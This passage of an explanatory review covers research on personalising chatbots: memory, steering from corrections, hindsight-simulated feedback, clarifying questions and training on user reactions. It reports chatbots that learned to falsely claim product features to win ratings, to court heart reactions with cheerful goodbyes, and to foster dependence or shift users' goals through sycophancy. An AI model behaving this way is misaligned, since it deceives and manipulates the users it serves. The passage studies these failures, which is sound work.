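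The researchers had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. This fixed superficial errors, such as irrelevant personal references, better than deeper ones, such as leaving out useful options. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. But the share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83.0% when it had no personal information.

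Models both neglect personal information and use too much of it, probably partly because the information varies in how prominent it is. Feng, Ma and Chersoni hid each preference in a history that averaged about 30,000 tokens, while Feng, Gan and colleagues put a stated preference right next to the question. Models may respond to how noticeable a fact is, when they should judge whether it matters for the request. If so, storing more facts about a user won't solve either problem.

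### When the right answer depends on the user

The best argument for using personal context is that some questions have no single answer that is good for everyone. Suppose two people ask for a strict diet to lose weight before a wedding, and one of them told the chatbot last month that she is recovering from an eating disorder. A plan that is reasonable for the other person could seriously harm her. What she said should count for a lot because it is strong evidence, unlike a guess about her personality.

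Experiments that average people's preferences can easily miss this benefit. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a Thai recipe, ten of them have a peanut allergy, and an allergic reaction is 200 times as bad as settling for a less tasty dish. Pad thai with peanuts is safe for 990 of them, so recommending it to everyone would probably do well in a blind comparison, even though ten allergic reactions would be as bad as 2,000 people settling for a less tasty dish.

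| Policy | People affected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend peanuts to everyone | 10 allergic reactions | 10 × 200 = 2,000 |
| Recommend peanuts to no one | 990 less tasty dishes | 990 × 1 = 990 |
| Check each person's allergies | None | 0 |

Without personal information, the safest policy makes the answer slightly worse for nearly everyone. If the chatbot knows who has the allergy, it can protect those ten people without affecting the other 990. An allergy is a fact about a person's body, so the chatbot can use it correctly without knowing what the person believes or feels.

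But the benefit depends on the chatbot using the fact every time. In tests by Feng, Ma and Chersoni, GPT-4o took 37.7% of explicitly stated preferences into account in its replies. At that rate, about six of the ten people with allergies would still get a recipe with peanuts. The true number could be higher, because health and medical preferences were used least across the systems tested. Preferences related to therapy and emotions were used second least, even though models recalled them best. The researchers suggest that using such information takes specialised knowledge, such as recognising that a pollen allergy matters for a picnic.

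The test does not measure harm, and most of the systems used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by late-2026 standards. Even so, the test shows why a memory feature could be dangerous. Someone who has told a chatbot about an allergy may stop mentioning it and assume that every recipe it suggests is safe. If the chatbot then forgets or ignores the allergy, they could be worse off than with a chatbot they know has no memory.

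Generic precautions can provide some of the same protection. A chatbot could say that pad thai contains peanuts, or ask everyone about allergies before suggesting a recipe. This works well for common and obvious risks, but less well for a person who doesn't realise that her condition is relevant. Listing every possible danger would make the one that mattered easy to miss. For health and safety, it therefore makes sense to use memory narrowly, by reliably including a few important facts in the model's input and checking them before every relevant answer.

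### Learning from a user's corrections

People often show what they want by correcting a reply. The learner driver might repeatedly tell a chatbot to shorten its answers, or to skip the encouragement and list the steps. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) turns such corrections into a change in the model's internal activity, without writing a profile or training the model further.

For each past conversation, they record the model's internal activity during its first reply and during a later reply that follows the user's corrections. They then average the differences over the user's S conversations:

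direction = [(after₁ − before₁) + … + (after_S − before_S)] / S

When the user asks something new, they add a small multiple of this direction to the model's activity:

new activity = usual activity + α × direction

The number α controls the strength of the change. Corrections about one topic should largely cancel out in the average, while a request the user repeats should remain.

The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. After each user had held 60 conversations with a model, another language model that had the user's profile compared replies on ten new topics. The results were summarised as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. With the best settings, steering raised Qwen3-8B's rating from 1364.0 to 1605.2. Under the usual Elo formula, this gap means the steered reply would win about 80% of comparisons against the ordinary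 one. The larger Qwen3-32B improved by a similar amount.

Much of this improvement may be generic. For five of the users, the researchers replaced the user's own direction with directions from other users. Ratings fell by 32 to 105 points, depending on the model and settings. With a gap of that size, the user's own direction would win only about 55% to 65% of direct comparisons. If steering with another user's direction keeps most of the benefit, many of the corrections probably reflect preferences that most of these users share. The same seems true of fine-tuning in PRISM-X, where most of the gain came from pooled ratings.

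Real users might differ more than these simulated ones, which could make personal directions more valuable. They might also correct a chatbot less consistently, which would make the directions harder to learn. The LinkedIn profiles described people's careers, so a language model had to invent how they like a chatbot to reply. Given how poorly GPT-4o predicted individual favourites in PRISM-X, only an experiment with real users can show whether the method captures how one person's preferences differ from other people's.

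A single direction also can't represent a preference that depends on the situation. The driver may want short answers about road signs but a long one about whether to give up driving. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a model on opposite answers to the same dilemma, such as a cautious one and a risky one. The model can then follow either preference and infer which one applies from a few examples of a user's choices. On multiple-choice questions, a version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the requested preference 88.9% of the time on average after this training, up from 51.9%. The researchers did not test whether users preferred the trained model's answers when asking their own questions.

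People may also care how a chatbot learns about them. Participants in PRISM-X gave methods that rely on explicit judgements or stated preferences an average acceptability rating of 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological characteristics. Steering from corrections is somewhere between these two kinds of method, because the user asked for each change but may not expect it to affect later conversations.

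Corrections also show only what a user wants to read. If the driver keeps telling the chatbot to stop bringing up her mistakes at junctions, the method could train it to leave out the advice she most needs before her fourth test.

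## Does training on long-run feedback help a model understand its user?

A driver who keeps telling a chatbot not to mention her mistakes at junctions may judge its advice differently after failing at a junction again. Training on that later judgement would favour advice that worked over advice that was pleasant to read. But the model could learn which advice tends to work without learning how this driver differs from others. Long-run feedback can help it learn those differences only if it has some way to tell drivers apart, and may help mainly by rewarding it for asking about the driver.

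### Why immediate ratings mislead

Someone who rates advice right after reading it has to predict what will happen if she follows it, and the advice can distort her prediction. Suppose one reply tells the driver that she was unlucky and should book the first available test. She now thinks she has an 80% chance of passing, but her real chance is 30%. Another reply tells her to practise junctions for a month first. That would give her a 60% chance, which she estimates correctly. Passing is worth 1 and failing is worth −1.

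| Reply | Chance she expects | Real chance | Value she expects | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book now" | 80% | 30% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| "Practise first" | 60% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If she rates replies by the value she expects from them, a model trained on her ratings will learn to tell her to book now, because she rates the more misleading reply higher. An error that raised her expectations equally for every reply would do no harm, since their ranking would stay the same.

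Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the two kinds of value foresight value and hindsight value. In simplified form:

foresight value = b(s₁) × EU(s₁) + b(s₂) × EU(s₂) + …

hindsight value = p(s₁) × EU(s₁) + p(s₂) × EU(s₂) + …

Here s₁ and s₂ are possible states of the world, such as the driver being ready for the test or not. EU(s) is the utility she can expect in state s, given what she will do after reading the reply. Utility is the sum of her gains and losses over time, with later ones counting for less. b(s) is the probability she gives to state s after reading the reply, and p(s) is the probability from a separate prediction that does not use the reply. A false claim in the reply can change b(s) but not p(s). The reply still affects hindsight value through what she does next, which is the effect a developer wants to measure.

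### Judging a purchase after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tested reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) mainly on shopping. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and often wants the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them.

A customer, played by a language model, talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides whether to buy anything. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks 8K. After learning the outcome, the customer chooses the shop with the better service, and training moves the chatbot towards the preferred replies. In the comparison condition, the customer chooses before learning the outcome, as in ordinary RLHF.

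A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. Otherwise, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, one chatbot trained with hindsight wrongly told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. Buying the $950 one gives a utility of 770/950, or 0.81.

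The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with two training methods. PPO uses a separate reward model, while DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Satisfaction and utility both run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

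With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while average utility fell to −0.71, which means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they required. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, or features that the shop's information did not mention. Hindsight worked even when the small chatbot's own model, a poor simulator, simulated the outcomes, with utility still at 0.12 after PPO.

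Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with versions of Llama 3 8B trained in the two ways. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. Returning it counted as regret.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
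|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, so people could not tell which chatbot was misleading them until they knew the outcome. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious harm. But participants saw the "long-run" outcome on the next screen, they had not chosen their own requirements, and each decision had a clearly right answer, which career or relationship advice rarely has.

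The training also used only simulated customers. In a separate check, the simulated customer agreed in all ten scenarios with the majority of 30 people about which shop was better. That shows it can predict what most shoppers prefer, but not that it can stand in for a particular shopper.

### Honesty about products or insight into people

The customers in these experiments told the chatbot what they needed, such as a TV with 8K resolution. The only other important thing to infer was that they preferred a low price, and they often said that too. The chatbot's gains therefore came from describing the products more truthfully, and the experiments give little evidence that it got better at working out what customers wanted.

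Results on other tests support this reading. After training only on shopping, the hindsight version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback. Learning more about shoppers would not by itself explain this improvement.

Honesty is still valuable to someone with unusual needs. If a chatbot describes three televisions accurately, each customer can apply her own preferences without the chatbot having to know them. This works less well for the learner driver, because an accurate description of the benefits of both tips and comfort provides neither useful tips nor much comfort.

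Liang and colleagues leave personalised simulation to future work. It would need simulated users who want different things and don't say what they want at the start. If the simulator made every driver react as most drivers do, feedback given after the outcome would train the chatbot to send everyone tips.

### What a question is worth

Suppose seventy of the hundred drivers will do better with tips and thirty with comfort, and that suitable advice is worth 1 and unsuitable advice −1. All of them send the same message, and the chatbot has no other information about them. Even if it is trained on perfect information about how each driver fared, it cannot learn to treat them differently, because its input is the same for every driver, as it was with pooled ratings.

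| Strategy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Comfort for everyone | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| Tips for everyone | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Ask, then give suitable advice | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

If a model can't ask the user questions, long-run feedback teaches it to always give tips. The feedback may still improve the generic answer. For example, if most drivers who enjoyed being comforted failed their test again, training would move the model towards giving tips.

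The last row assumes that the driver's answer to one question, such as "Would you like tips, or would you rather talk about how it went?", shows which kind of advice will suit her. It subtracts 0.1 for the time and annoyance of answering. Asking is then worth more than twice as much as sending everyone tips. Feedback on the final outcome rewards the chatbot for finding out who it is talking to, although nobody has labelled the drivers or told the chatbot to model them.

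Immediate ratings can remove this incentive. A question has not helped the driver yet, so a rater might give it 0 for usefulness and subtract 0.1 for the bother. The question would score −0.1 and tips would score 0.4, so training would teach the chatbot never to ask.

Outcome feedback doesn't always favour asking questions, though. If 95% of drivers needed tips, sending everyone tips would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, the same as asking. Drivers may also misjudge what will help them. If their answers led to suitable advice only 75% of the time, asking would be worth 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4, no better than tips for everyone. A well-trained model should therefore ask when people's needs vary a lot and their answers are informative.

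### Training that looks beyond the next reply

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that ordinary preference data had taught models to guess what users meant. Annotators compare single replies, so they may prefer a complete answer that assumes one meaning over a clarifying question that leaves the request unanswered. For example, "football" means different sports to different people, and the models of the time picked one without asking.

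Zhang and colleagues instead simulated several users who had asked the same question but expected different answers. Each user replied to the model's clarifying question and judged the answer that followed. The training data favoured whichever first reply satisfied the most users. Ties went to the direct answer, which discouraged unnecessary questions. On three small models, this method improved a combined measure of correct and missing answers by 4 to 5 points compared with training on single replies.

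Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average result:

reward for a reply = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

The reward R combines task success with a score for how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for the amount of text. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user did not ask for. Another first asks about the user's requirements. A judge that scored only each reply's immediate helpfulness rated the code higher, but the forward-looking reward was clearly higher for the questions.

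Wu and colleagues then tested the trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on a different task that mixed ambiguous and clear questions.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification of ambiguous questions much more often than GPT-4o did, but it also asked about more than a quarter of the clear ones. If failing to ask about an ambiguous question is as bad as asking about a clear one, CollabLLM does better than GPT-4o only when more than about 38% of questions are ambiguous. The engagement score may have contributed to the unnecessary requests, since it could reward asking regardless of need.

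In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. A version that was only instructed to ask questions was slower than both, and one participant complained that it asked the same things repeatedly. Learning when to ask therefore seems to matter more than asking often. Participants rated the assistant at the end of the session, so the ratings don't measure whether the documents went on to serve their purpose.

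These methods can help a model treat people as individuals without making it better at inferring what they think. A chatbot that asks the driver what she wants and follows her answer bases its reply on something that distinguishes her from other drivers. It only had to infer from her first message that her request was unclear.

### Training on what real users do

Companies can also learn from the behaviour of real users, although most of the behaviour they can easily record is immediate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people gave to about one message in a thousand in Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared the resulting chatbots on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

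| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, in the most extreme cases after every message. Its tone also became more cheerful, and both trained versions ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original. When a user said their day was going badly, the original chatbot asked what was on their mind, while a reply that scored higher for hearts offered reassurance and a list of resources. This fits the worry that rewarding immediate approval makes a chatbot less likely to find out what is wrong. Reactions increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship.

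Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with people returning. New users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week when the share of their first-day messages that received hearts was ten percentage points higher. But people who already like a chatbot may react and return more often. Returning is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since a driver who passes her test may have no reason to come back. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

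A user's next message often contains more information than a heart. In March 2026, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, introduced a way to train on such messages without ratings. After the user replies, the model calculates how likely each token of its earlier answer would have been if it had known what the user would say next:

training signal for a token = log [P(token, knowing the follow-up) / P(token, without it)]

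Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The model gives the extra words a lower probability when the complaint is in its context, so their signal is negative and training discourages them. A follow-up on an unrelated subject produces a signal close to zero.

Training on 14,000 real conversations improved Qwen3-8B slightly on general benchmarks, which shows that follow-up messages can improve a generic model. Its score on one test of following instructions, for example, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The researchers tested personalisation with simulated users. For one who preferred short, casual and beginner-friendly replies, the trained model's replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When a user's preferences switched to the opposite after 250 interactions, the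 model soon reversed its behaviour, so it had learned more than a style most users like. But these preferences were about style, which a user can judge immediately.

A follow-up message can also be misleading if the user does not know how things turned out. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small models handle simulated customer-service requests and train each night on the conversations in which the customer seemed satisfied. The customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. One customer thanked the agent for cancelling flights when it had not completed the task. The agent had succeeded in only about 20% of the conversations chosen for training.

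Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that the larger model completed fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell, to 13%, in a version trained only on real successes, so the misleading thanks may explain only part of the drop. Reading the customers' emotions better would not have fixed the problem, because they were sincerely grateful. Fixing it requires checking the outcome or waiting until the customer discovers what happened.

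### Waiting for the consequences

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) tested a way to collect people's later judgements of chatbot conversations. Their browser extension asks people to rate certain conversations, such as those about travel or shopping. If a related email arrives later, such as a booking confirmation, the extension asks them to rate the conversation again. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

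Trust ratings changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. The statistical evidence for a general fall in trust is weak (p = 0.045), because the researchers tested five kinds of rating. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 20%. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

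In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and could overrule its advice. With users' permission, the company would ask them days or weeks later about things like regret and progress towards goals.

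One obstacle is delay, since the company may have replaced the model that advised the driver by the time she takes her next test. Anderson and colleagues suggest training another model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its early part, so that the chatbot can learn sooner. But unless the conversation revealed something distinctive about the driver, that model could make only a generic forecast about her.

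It is also hard to know whether the advice caused the outcome. The driver may pass because of a new instructor or an easy route, and nobody can see what would have happened with the other reply. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that an email about a booking does not show that the chatbot influenced the booking.

A company could give different replies to drivers at random and compare their pass rates. If 50% passed after one reply and 53% after the other, it would usually need more than 4,000 drivers per reply to detect the difference reliably. This would show which reply works better on average. Finding out which works better for a small group, such as drivers who stall on hills, would take thousands of drivers from that group, so noisy outcomes push training back towards generic answers.

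Linking outcomes to advice more accurately usually requires more personal data. To connect advice with a test result, a company might need the driver's emails, location or later conversations. The browser extension keeps browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission to share only the relevant period after each event. This protects people better than permanent access, but those who agree to share may differ from those who refuse, so a model trained on the first group's outcomes may suit the second group less well.

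### When advice changes what people want

A later judgement is also unreliable if the chatbot has changed the user's standards. Suppose the driver wants a licence, so she values giving up at −1. Over several weeks, the chatbot persuades her that driving is not for her, and she now values giving up at 1. A follow-up survey would record a success, although the advice failed by her original standards. Training on such surveys could reward a chatbot for making people easier to satisfy.

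The definition of hindsight value holds the person's preferences fixed, but in real life they can change during the conversation. Anderson and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on the models and less willing to act for the benefit of others. A dependent user may keep giving high ratings for months.

Advice can change someone's mind without manipulating them. The driver who took lessons only to please her father might be better off giving up, and a good adviser could help her realise it. A company could ask her at the start what she hopes to achieve, and later judge the advice by both that answer and her new one. But if she had written "pass my test" because her father was reading over her shoulder, her first answer would reflect what she wanted less reliably than her new one.
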